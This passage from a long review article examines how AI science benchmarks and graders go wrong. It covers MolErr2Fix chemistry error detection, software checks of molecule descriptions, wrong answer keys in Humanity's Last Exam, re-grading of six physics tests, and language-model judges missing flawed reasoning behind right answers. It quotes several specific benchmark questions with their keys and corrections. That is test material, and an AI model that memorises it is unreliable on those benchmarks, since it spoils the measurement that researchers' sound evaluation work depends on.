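| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.6 | 31.6 | 20.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 35.4 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 52.3 | 60.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 48.9 | 24.1 | 43.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.5 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| ChemLLM-chat-DPO | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

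(The published F1 for o4-mini is 53.5, but its recall and precision give 48.9. The paper seems to have swapped its value with that of DeepSeek's reasoning model.)

Grok-3 had the best detection score, with 76.8% recall and 58.7% precision. For comparison, a program that always listed all six error types would have 100% recall. The descriptions contain 2.27 errors on average, so if these were always of different types, the program's precision would be 2.27/6, or 38%, and its F1 would be 55. Some errors in a description share a type, so both figures would be lower in practice. Grok-3 is clearly better than this program, while GPT-4o and Claude may be little or no better.

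ChemLLM-chat-DPO, a model specialised for chemistry, had 100% recall but only 4.2% precision, so its replies must have contained a lot besides the right answers. Always listing all six types would give a precision of at least 17% if every description contains an error. This result is a good reason never to report recall alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that the three specialist models they tested could not follow instructions with several steps, so the models' low scores are weak evidence of how much chemistry they know.

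GPT-4o was especially poor at detecting composition and position errors, with F1 scores of 12.7% and 7.9%. Position errors include writing "meta" for "para", which also barely changes text-overlap scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that models respond to how a text reads, and that their training text contains little about counting atoms or numbering positions.

The localisation scores need careful reading because they depend partly on how much text a model quoted. To pass, the text shared by the model's quoted passage and the chemists' marked passage had to make up at least half of everything that either had marked. The chemists' passages averaged 420 characters, in descriptions that averaged 652, so a model that quoted only "meta-position" could fail even if that was exactly where the error lay. The large gain from five examples, from 35.4% to 60.1% for GPT-4o, may partly reflect learning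 how much text to quote.

GPT-4o also graded the explanations and corrections, although it was one of the models being tested. This is safer than the ChemCrow experiment, where the judge had no reference answer, because here GPT-4o saw the chemists' explanation and only had to decide whether the model's had the same meaning. But an error can have more than one good explanation, and a judge told to be strict about meaning could fail a sound one that differs from the chemists'. Wu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o's verdicts matched a chemist's, so the best scores, 43.1% for explanation and 12.5% for correction, could be too low or too high.

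The researchers also scored the explanations with BLEU, and the results illustrate the problem with word matching. According to GPT-4o's verdicts, o4-mini wrote the best explanations, but its BLEU score was 0.4 out of 100, tied for the lowest of any general-purpose model.

Another limit is that the researchers built the test from faulty descriptions, so it can't measure how often a model would object to a correct one. A working chemist would need to know that to judge the model's specificity.

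### Newer models

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published MolErr2Fix results for 2026 models. The closest evidence is on how well newer models read SMILES strings. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) compared 16 models and found that GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the functional groups in ChEBI-20 molecules with F1 scores of 0.849 and 0.818. Larger, more expensive models in the same families may do better.

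These scores are encouraging because functional groups were also the most common source of error in Wu and colleagues' collection. But the models still make a fair number of mistakes, and naming the groups in a molecule is a different task from noticing that a fluent paragraph has one of them wrong. *ChemInsight* (2026), published in November, reports that reasoning models were correct about 90% of the time when connecting a recognised compound with its properties, compared with about 76% for other models. It still calls SMILES "a major technical bottleneck". Today's best models would probably beat Grok-3's score of 66.6 on detection, but this is a guess because no one has run the test.

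Another approach is to give the model more information than the SMILES string. In *MolLangData*, Cai, He and colleagues (2026) started from each molecule's systematic name, which chemists construct by fixed rules. They extended OPSIN, a program that parses such names, to write out the rings, side chains and attachment points. A language model then used this information, along with the name and the SMILES string, to write the description. The model also had to count the atoms in its description, and the researchers discarded any description with the wrong count.

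One way to check a description is to see whether a reader can rebuild the exact molecule from it alone. This is a much stricter test than matching words. A description that says "meta" instead of "para" leads to a different molecule, and software can detect the difference with certainty. In one study, language models and human experts tried to rebuild a sample of 2,000 molecules this way, and 98.6% of the descriptions passed.

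That figure depended on expert review. A language model can fail to rebuild a molecule because the description is wrong or because the model misread a correct one. People later confirmed 626 descriptions that the automatic check had rejected. A successful rebuild is therefore strong evidence that a description is correct, while a failed one is mainly a reason for a person to check the description. The method also tests only structure, so it cannot be used to check statements about what a drug does in the body.

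### Checking descriptions by software

In *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, Cook and Masala (2026) propose a framework that checks a description in three separate ways and reports the results side by side. They tried it on 451 antibacterial compounds with three fairly small models: MolT5, the general-purpose LLaMA 3.1, and TxGemma, which Google developed for work on medicines.

The chemical check uses RDKit, a widely used chemistry toolkit. A program searches the description for structural claims, such as "contains a hydroxyl group". RDKit works out from the SMILES string what the molecule contains, and the program labels each claim as verified or hallucinated. It also lists features that the description omitted. The check covers 21 functional groups, ring sizes, peptide sequences and several properties, including molecular weight.

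A second program scores the language. The grammar score is 1 − (error rate/0.05), with a minimum of zero, so one grammatical error in 100 words gives 0.8 and five give zero. Finally, the framework searches the text of DrugBank, a database of medicines, for the description's chemical and medical terms and flags any it does not find as possible hallucinations.

Cook and Masala score grammar and chemistry separately, and the descriptions of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, show why. LLaMA misidentified it as formaldehyde but scored 1.000 for grammar. TxGemma identified it correctly but scored 0.808 for grammar, and MolT5, which wrongly called it a ketone, scored 0.783. A single average of grammar and chemistry would have hidden what went wrong in each case.

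The framework also exposed plausible but inaccurate numbers. LogP measures how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water, and each unit represents a factor of ten. TxGemma gave a LogP value in 94.2% of its outputs and was wrong by an average of 2.6 units, or a factor of nearly 400. LLaMA gave a value less often and was about equally inaccurate. MolT5 almost never gave one. These errors are relative to RDKit's estimates, which are calculated from the compound's structure rather than measured. RDKit makes errors too, but that probably doesn't account for most of a discrepancy this large.

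Cook and Masala describe the framework as a proof of concept and acknowledge several weaknesses. They set the thresholds for the language scores by judgement and have yet to calibrate them against descriptions marked by people. If the program misreads a claim, the chemical check will test the wrong thing. DrugBank may lack valid but uncommon terms, so some flags will be false alarms. They report no comparison with chemists' verdicts, so the framework's sensitivity and precision are unknown.

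The program also accepts names of functional groups that differ by up to three letters, to allow for variations in terminology. But "amine" and "amide" differ by only one letter, and "ester" and "ether" by two, though they are chemically different groups. Unless another rule keeps them apart, the program could accept one for the other.

Other errors fall outside the framework. The DrugBank check tests whether a term appears in the database's text, not whether the sentence around it is true. A description saying that an antibiotic activates an enzyme it actually blocks could pass, because the enzyme's name is in the record. The chemical check does not cover positions on a ring or mirror-image forms. If a description puts the trifluoromethyl group at meta instead of para, the group is still present, the ring still has six atoms, and the weight and grammar are still correct.

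## Science exams with wrong answer keys and faulty graders

In the ChemCrow experiment, a language-model judge gave high marks to chemistry that experts rejected. Tests with an answer key can produce the opposite error, where the grader marks an answer wrong but an expert who works through the problem finds that the model was right or that the question has no single correct answer. In the test results, this looks just like a hallucination, because the model has confidently contradicted the key.

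### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, wanted questions that leading models could not answer, because models already scored above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

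The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they selected the questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors submitted each question with an answer and an explanation, and software then tested it on several models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question advanced only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could advance if one model got it right, since that might be luck. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors improve these, and the organisers and reviewers chose the final set from about 6,000 candidates.

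If a contributor's answer is wrong, this method counts a model's correct answer as a failure, and the question goes forward. Reviewers could have caught such questions, but the organisers did not expect them to check every solution in full. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

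A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the filter removes every question where the models' answer matches the key. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. The models will rarely make the same mistake as the contributor, so nearly all of the 50 bad questions remain too. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 50/240, or 21%. Better models raise the share further. If they solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those remain, and about half of the remaining questions have a wrong key.

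One HLE question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key lists oganesson, element 118. Physicists in Russia first made oganesson that year, but they made only an atom or two, and each atom lasts about a thousandth of a second, so Earth contained none for practically all of 2002. Calculations also suggest that oganesson would be a solid at room temperature and more reactive than the other elements in its column of the periodic table, so it may be neither noble nor a gas. The natural answer is radon, the scarcest noble gas that occurs in nature.

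A model that sensibly answers "radon" instead of the key's "oganesson" gets no credit, and that failure qualifies the question for the exam. A contributor could defend oganesson as a trick answer, and Metacelsus complained in the online discussion *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that the question writers were after "gotchas". The official grader cannot correct the score, because it is a language model instructed not to argue for any answer except the key's.

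### Three audits of the same exam

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE in July 2025. Ríos (2025) summarises the method in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. An agent called Crow and independent experts checked the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. The literature directly contradicted the rest, which FutureHouse put at 29 ± 3.7%.

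The HLE organisers then made their own estimate for questions in biology, chemistry and health, and added it to their paper alongside one for the whole exam. In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published *HLE-Verified*, an audit of all 2,500 questions carried out as a project of the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Audit | Questions | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
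| HLE organisers | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers assess the question and the author can reply | About 18% |
| HLE organisers | A sample of 200 from the whole exam | Auditors, authors and organisers discuss each reported error until they agree | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts must positively confirm both question and answer | 668 sound, 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain |

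Most of the gap between FutureHouse's figure and the organisers' seems to come from how many experts must object before a question is counted. When the organisers counted every question that at least one expert objected to, their figure for biology, chemistry and health rose from 18% to 25%, fairly close to FutureHouse's 29%.

Counting every objection will mark some sound questions as faulty, because experts make mistakes too. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 5% of sound questions, at least one of three independent reviewers would object to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of them. The organisers report cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer others doubted. They also argue that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and are hard to verify in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

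The point about unpublished experiments is a weak defence of the exam. An answer that only its writer can confirm may be true, but nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong. Question writers also had a reason to defend their questions, since an accepted question could bring a prize and co-authorship of the paper. The organisers' lower figures probably exclude more false alarms, but they may also leave out real errors that question writers successfully disputed.

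The results of HLE-Verified look much worse, with only 27% of the questions sound as written, mostly because it used a different standard. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts assess each question, ran several models on it eight times, and then had their own experts decide. They classified a question as sound only if there was positive evidence for both the question and the answer. The 689 uncertain questions are therefore not known to be wrong, and many need specialist knowledge or sources that the team did not have.

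The 1,143 repairs also overstate the number of wrong keys, because Zhai and colleagues corrected explanations as well as questions and answers, and a faulty explanation doesn't affect a model's score. Their results allow a rough estimate of how many repairs affect scores. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, a gain of 38.0 percentage points. It rose by 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. If the model did equally well on the unchanged questions both times, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the set. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models also give 26%.

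About a quarter of the text-only questions seem to have had a fault that could affect a score. This figure is close to FutureHouse's, but it covers all subjects and includes unclear wording as well as wrong answers. In biology and medicine, nearly all the faulty answers were simply wrong. One question concerned a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most movements of the eye. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

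The new answer key may lean towards answers that models tend to give, because models helped with the repairs. Experts could re-examine a question when strong models repeatedly failed it, and the models that proposed repairs had access to other models' earlier answers. However, the experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's model did not gain more than its competitors.

The repairs changed the scores of all seven models in the published results by about 8 to 12 points on the whole text-only set, but did not change their order. Gemini 3 Pro was first and Grok 4.1 last before and after. A faulty key of this kind seems to affect claims about absolute scores, such as "the best models fail 60% of expert questions", more than rankings.

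Wrong keys also distort measurements of overconfidence. HLE has models state their confidence, and the organisers reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, which is hallucination even on Kim and colleagues' narrow definition. On the questions that changed, the repairs reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 63 to 28. Much of its apparent overconfidence there came from the faulty questions and keys.

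### Re-grading six physics tests

HLE-Verified mainly examined questions and answer keys. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a team led by Yale University (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also examined the grader. The team asked physicists to review six tests on which leading models had apparently done badly. Three of the tests, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, draw on exercises like those in courses and competitions. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: the physics part of HLE; CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids; and CritPt, a set of research-level challenges.

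The reviewers gave each case one of three labels:

- Model error: the question and the key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- Grader error: the question and the key are sound, and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejects it.
- Benchmark error: the question or the key is defective, for example because the key is wrong or the question leaves out a necessary assumption.

PHYBench's grader, which scores a formula by how much editing separates it from the key, gave zero to a correct answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In the problem, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table with a rope around them, and a fourth ball sits on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope. The top ball pushes each lower ball outwards with a force of P/(3√2), and the rope pulls each one inwards with √3T. Setting the two equal gives T = P/(3√6), which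 was the model's answer. The key has √6P/18, which is the same answer with the top and bottom multiplied by √6.

In a PRISM-Physics problem about a diver, the grader rejected an answer that matched the key in every part. The differences were trivial, such as writing "x(t)" instead of "x" for the diver's depth.

An HLE question about starlight has a plain benchmark error. For one observer, the apparent angle between any two of four stars is the same. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find

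(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

where θ₁₄ is the angle that the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ the angle between stars 3 and 4. Motion changes the angles, but by a rule of relativity it leaves certain ratios of products of these (1 − cos θ) terms unchanged. Since the first observer sees equal angles, the required ratio must equal

(1 − cos θ₁₂) / (1 − cos θ₂₃) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

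or about 0.59. The key has −√2. One can see that this is wrong without any relativity, because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the ratio can be negative. The contributor had the right formula and made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

Another faulty question penalised the model for admitting that it could not answer. PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three possible times, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient. The answer key gives 33 nanoseconds, so a model that guessed would have had a one-in-three chance of credit. Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive to guess, which the defective question makes worse.

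For four of the tests, reviewers examined the questions on which the original grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol:

| | Questions reviewed | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| All four | 250 | 12 | 95 | 143 |

On the three tests drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases were benchmark or grader errors. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules, account for nearly all the grader errors. UGPhysics had only three grader errors, probably because a language-model judge rechecks answers that the rules reject. This fits Moon's finding that such a judge, when given the answer key, recognises correct answers much better than fixed rules do.

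If a rejected answer counts as a flag for a model error, these graders had a precision of 12/250, or 4.8%. Precision would be higher for a weaker model, which makes more real mistakes.

GPT-5.6-Sol's answer is correct by definition only in the 95 cases labeled as grader errors. A benchmark error takes precedence over the other labels, so a case with a defective question gets that label even if the model's answer was also wrong. The figures therefore don't show that the model was right 238 times out of 250.

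The reviewers examined questions from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt whether or not the model had failed them. They found benchmark errors in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they reviewed. One CritPt challenge was to find the energy of a magnetic system, but its wording did not specify which of two common conventions to use for the spins, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

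### What raised the scores

Ansari and colleagues then tested the models again. They removed the defective questions from the first four tests, repaired most of those in the other two, and graded everything with a language-model judge. These are the average scores of GPT-5.6-Sol:

| | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
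| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

They conclude that the tests substantially understated how well leading models solve clearly stated physics problems. The evidence for this is good, but the size of each rise should be interpreted carefully because the questions changed between the two scores.

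Removing questions can account for the model's whole gain on HLE-Physics, from 47.3% to 78.7%. The original score is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. The team removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in a separate run. If the model also earned nothing on them in the scored run, removing them would raise its score to 95.5/116, or 82%, without changing any grades.

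On PRISM-Physics, by contrast, removing the 26 defective questions would raise the score from 13.0% to at most 13/74, or 18%, so the rest of the rise to 94.6% must come mostly from the new grader. On PHYBench, the old grader also affected the models' ranking. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored well below Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but after the correction it was slightly ahead of both. A rule-based grader can apparently penalize one model's way of writing formulas more than another's.

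Removing a defective question is reasonable, since a wrong answer to it is weak evidence about the model. But on these four tests, the reviewers looked for defects only among the questions GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Any defective questions the model had passed stayed in the test and counted toward its score. If HLE-Physics contained 15 such questions, removing them too would lower the corrected score from 78.7% to about 75.5%.

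The same choice hid wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The four audits covered 502 questions, and reviewers saw none of the 252 that the model passed. A formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which deals with imperfect human graders but applies equally to software, shows why this matters:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Let θ be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, α the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and r the score it reports. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time (θ = 0.8), and the grader accepts 60% of its correct answers (s = 0.6) and 30% of its wrong ones (α = 0.3). The reported score is r = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54, which is too low. If the grader is then fixed to accept every correct answer (s = 1) but still accepts 30% of the wrong ones, the score becomes 0.8 + 0.06 = 0.86, which is too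 high.

An audit of rejected answers gives information about s but not α. In physics, α is probably small when the answer is a formula or a long number, because a wrong calculation will rarely produce it by chance. It could be larger for multiple-choice questions. The audit run also allowed up to five attempts at each PHYBench and HLE-Physics question, and reviewers did not see a question if any attempt was accepted.

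The reviewers' verdicts are another source of uncertainty. For the four tests, the reviewers were doctoral students in physics. Two of them independently reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%), which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of the disagreements, one reviewer blamed the grader and the other blamed the question or key, so neither blamed the model. Only the other 22 were about whether the model had made an error. Even if all 22 were counted as model errors and none were already among the 12 identified, there would be at most 34 model errors in 250 cases.

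More seriously, the reviewers saw the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review before deciding. If a fluent but wrong argument persuaded both reviewers, checking whether they agreed would not detect the error. Another 54 questions had only one reviewer.

The CritPt result is the most striking and the hardest to check. Its original score comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and covers all 70 challenges. The Yale team lacked the experts to review 14 of them, but leaving those out can't explain much of the difference. Even if the model had failed all 14, its original score on the other 56 would have been only 40%. It scored 82.6% on those 56, with their original wording, when the Yale team graded it. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the two groups ran and graded the test rather than from the repairs to the questions.

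Outsiders can't tell exactly what went wrong in the original grading, because CritPt's official solutions are private and the grading service reports only overall scores. The Yale reviewers had to solve the challenges themselves, with one reviewer per challenge. They could use AI tools but were responsible for verifying the results. If a reviewer relied too heavily on a model, the new answer key could contain the same mistake as the answers it was meant to grade.

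The higher score has some independent support. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, and that its Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. Scores on the original test also seem to have stopped rising. Sous, one of the Yale authors, reports in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better than 32% on the uncorrected test. A plateau would be expected if faults in the test were holding scores down, but it could also mean that the remaining challenges are very hard.

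Some genuine errors remained after the corrections. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. In one, the model had to derive three numbers and add them. It correctly found 48, 16 and 128 every time, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128, which gives about 0.09 instead of 192. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it used a rule about the centre of mass to relate where the fragments landed. The rule applies to the positions of all the fragments at one moment, but these fragments could land at different times. The automated grader was right to reject both answers, and an expert would also recognise the mistakes.

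### When the experts correct their own solutions

The strongest evidence that an answer key is wrong comes from the person who wrote it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists and gave them to five AI agents, models that could run programs and, in one version of the test, search the web. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less to solve without AI.

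To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, the researchers rewrote problems to have numerical answers where they could. One problem, for example, asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. They added values for the axion's mass and speed and the material's properties, so the answer became a pair of numbers. With this method, P/(3√6) and √6P/18 would both equal 0.136 if the weight P were 1.

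GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues took these back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the experts had corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. It missed one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The expected solution to that problem depends on what the researchers call "some play on the terms in the prompt".

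These experts had derived the original answers and knew their subfields, so their change of mind is stronger evidence than the verdict of a reviewer new to the problem. The answers were also numbers from well-defined calculations, so fluent writing was less likely to persuade anyone.

The checking was still uneven. A solution got a second look if it differed from Astra's, but a mistake that Astra and the expert had both made would have gone unnoticed. Such shared mistakes are possible because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems. An analysis after the final runs also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use. The answer key now accepts the conventions used in those runs, but a new model could choose another valid one and lose the point. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each version of the test, so a difference of one or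 two problems between agents means little.

The same few wrong solutions would have mattered much less for a weaker model. If four of the 50 solutions in the key had stayed wrong, Astra would have had five apparent errors, only one of them real. GLM 5.3, an open-weights model, failed 29 problems with web access, so the faulty key would have added at most four false errors to its 29 real ones. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to a specialist. For example, one problem was set in four-dimensional spacetime, but GLM and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them.

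Researchers can also look for errors in a key by checking the questions on which models disagree with it. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes Liang Yue and Eric Vance's study of MMLU, one of the older tests that HLE's organisers considered too easy. They ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions and examined 69 with disputed keys. The key was wrong in 63 of them, a precision of 91%, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61. This method can't find a wrong key that the models agree with.

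## Physics solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning

Even after Ansari and colleagues corrected the physics tests, a model got full credit for any correct final answer, so scores of around 90% don't show how often the reasoning was sound, and someone has to read the working to find out.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested whether language-model judges can detect wrong reasoning behind a right answer. One of the solutions they collected was about a mute, a small weight that clips onto the bridge of a violin. The question asked which parameters in a model of the violin the mute would change, and whether the last one in the group (μ, a₂, f₂) would go up or down. The last one is f₂, a resonance frequency, but the language model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude a₂ would decrease. Its answer was correct only by luck, because the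 added mass also lowers f₂.

### Finding the first false statement

The team, led from Durham University, started with the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and kept those that had no images, had one exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One question on metal fatigue, for example, depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. This left 79 questions, and the team corrected the reference answers to 14 of them.

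GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions in total. Any mistakes were the models' own, because the researchers planted none.

Each solution then needed one label for whether the final answer was correct and another for the first step, if any, that stated something false. A false equation counted as an error even if the model later corrected it or never used it. An abandoned approach or an omitted proof did not. For example, if a problem has a body falling from height R and step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, step 2 is the first error, even if a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final answer.

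Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 in a debate, in which they criticised each other's verdicts over several rounds. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels and settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The result was:

| | No error | Error in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
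| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

The 24 errors behind right answers are the hidden errors, because nothing about the answer gives them away.

The labels are less certain than they appear in the table. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether there was an error. They agreed on the exact step where the error occurred only 43% of the time, or 64% within one step. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of the solutions that both had labelled. The lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 hidden-error labels.

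### How well the judges did without the answer

Eight other models acted as judges. Each was given the problem and the complete solution, but not the reference answer, and reported whether the solution contained an error and where the first one was.

| Judge | Share of solutions flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.945 | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
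| Qwen3-32B | 0.646 | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.300 | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.544 | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.283 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.232 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.447 | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 0.350 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

The average balanced accuracy was 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity, but only because it flagged almost everything. Fable 5 was the best judge overall, finding nearly three quarters of the errors and wrongly flagging only about 4% of the sound solutions. Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its score probably understates what it can do.

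Gemini 3.1 Pro judged some of its own solutions, so self-preference is again a possible concern. It was not clearly more lenient with them, but the comparison was too small to detect a difference much below 20 percentage points.

### What the answer adds

The researchers then gave the judges the reference answer, told them it was correct, and warned them that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

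| Average over eight judges | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Specificity | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Sensitivity, all errors | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Sensitivity, errors behind wrong answers | about 0.65 | about 0.95 |
| Sensitivity, hidden errors | about 0.52 | about 0.44 |
| Exact localisation | 0.261 | 0.379 |

(The values marked "about" follow from other figures in the paper.)

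The overall improvement did not extend to hidden errors. Sensitivity to errors behind wrong answers rose by 0.299, while sensitivity to hidden errors changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). The judges may have become somewhat worse at finding hidden errors, or they may not have changed.

The simplest explanation is that the judges were comparing answers. If a solution ends with 12 and the reference answer is 15, a judge can detect that there is a mistake without following the physics. Comparing answers can't reveal faulty reasoning in a solution that also ends with 15. Even Qwen3-32B, which was close to chance without the reference answer, found 96% of the errors behind wrong answers when it had the reference, and Fable 5 found 99%.

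In a second experiment, the judges gave a verdict before they saw the answer. After seeing it, they reversed their verdicts on 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had originally passed, but only 18.0% of those with hidden errors. Compared with a control in which they reconsidered without seeing the answer, they withdrew an extra 41% of their mistaken flags on sound solutions, but also an extra 19% of their correct flags on hidden errors.

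### A checker that never reads the solution

Yeadon and colleagues compared the judges with a simple rule that flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the reference answer. This rule catches 83 of the 107 solutions with errors, because those 83 have wrong answers. It flags none of the 130 sound solutions, because they all have right answers.

- Sensitivity: 83/107 = 0.776
- Specificity: 130/130 = 1
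- Balanced accuracy: (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888

This is better than Fable 5's 0.844 without the answer and the judges' average of 0.796 with it. But the rule misses all 24 hidden errors and can't be used to locate errors within a solution.

The rule's score is high because wrong answers were much more common than hidden errors. If stronger models produced only 10 wrong answers but the same 24 hidden errors, the rule's sensitivity would fall to 10/34 and its balanced accuracy to about 0.65. A method that does well on today's solutions could therefore do much worse as models get more answers right, unless hidden errors become rarer too.

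Leaving out the solutions with wrong answers gives a fairer test of whether the judges can check reasoning. On the remaining 154, the rule scores exactly 0.5. The judges averaged 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it, so most of their apparent skill disappears. These averages cover a very mixed group of judges, and the strongest may well have done better.

### Where is the error?

Exact localisation (naming the first false step) rose from 0.261 to 0.379 when the judges had the answer, a smaller gain than the rise in sensitivity. The share of errors they missed or failed to place fell by about 22 percentage points, but the share they placed at too late a step rose by 14. The judges may have worked backwards from the wrong answer and stopped at the first problem they met, though the experiment can't confirm this.

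Some of these failures may be due to ambiguous labels, since people also disagreed about the exact step where the error occurred. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all gave the same step, the judges' localisation score was 0.382 without the answer and 0.632 with it. These solutions probably contain the clearest errors, so the judges would be expected to do better on them. But having the answer still helped when the labels agreed, so the gain does not seem to come from ambiguous labels.

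Localisation was best (0.418) when the judges gave a verdict first and saw the answer afterwards. It was worst (0.196) when they saw one step at a time, with the later steps and the answer hidden. That test also required a separate decision at every step, so hiding the ending may not be the only reason for the low score.

### How serious were the hidden errors?

Most of them did little damage to the argument. Yeadon and colleagues divided the 24 into four groups.

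In eight cases, the model either corrected the error or abandoned the line of thought containing it. In one solution in quantum information theory, the model first gave the Choi rank as 1. A few steps later, it calculated that the rank was d, the dimension of the system, and it finished with the right formula.

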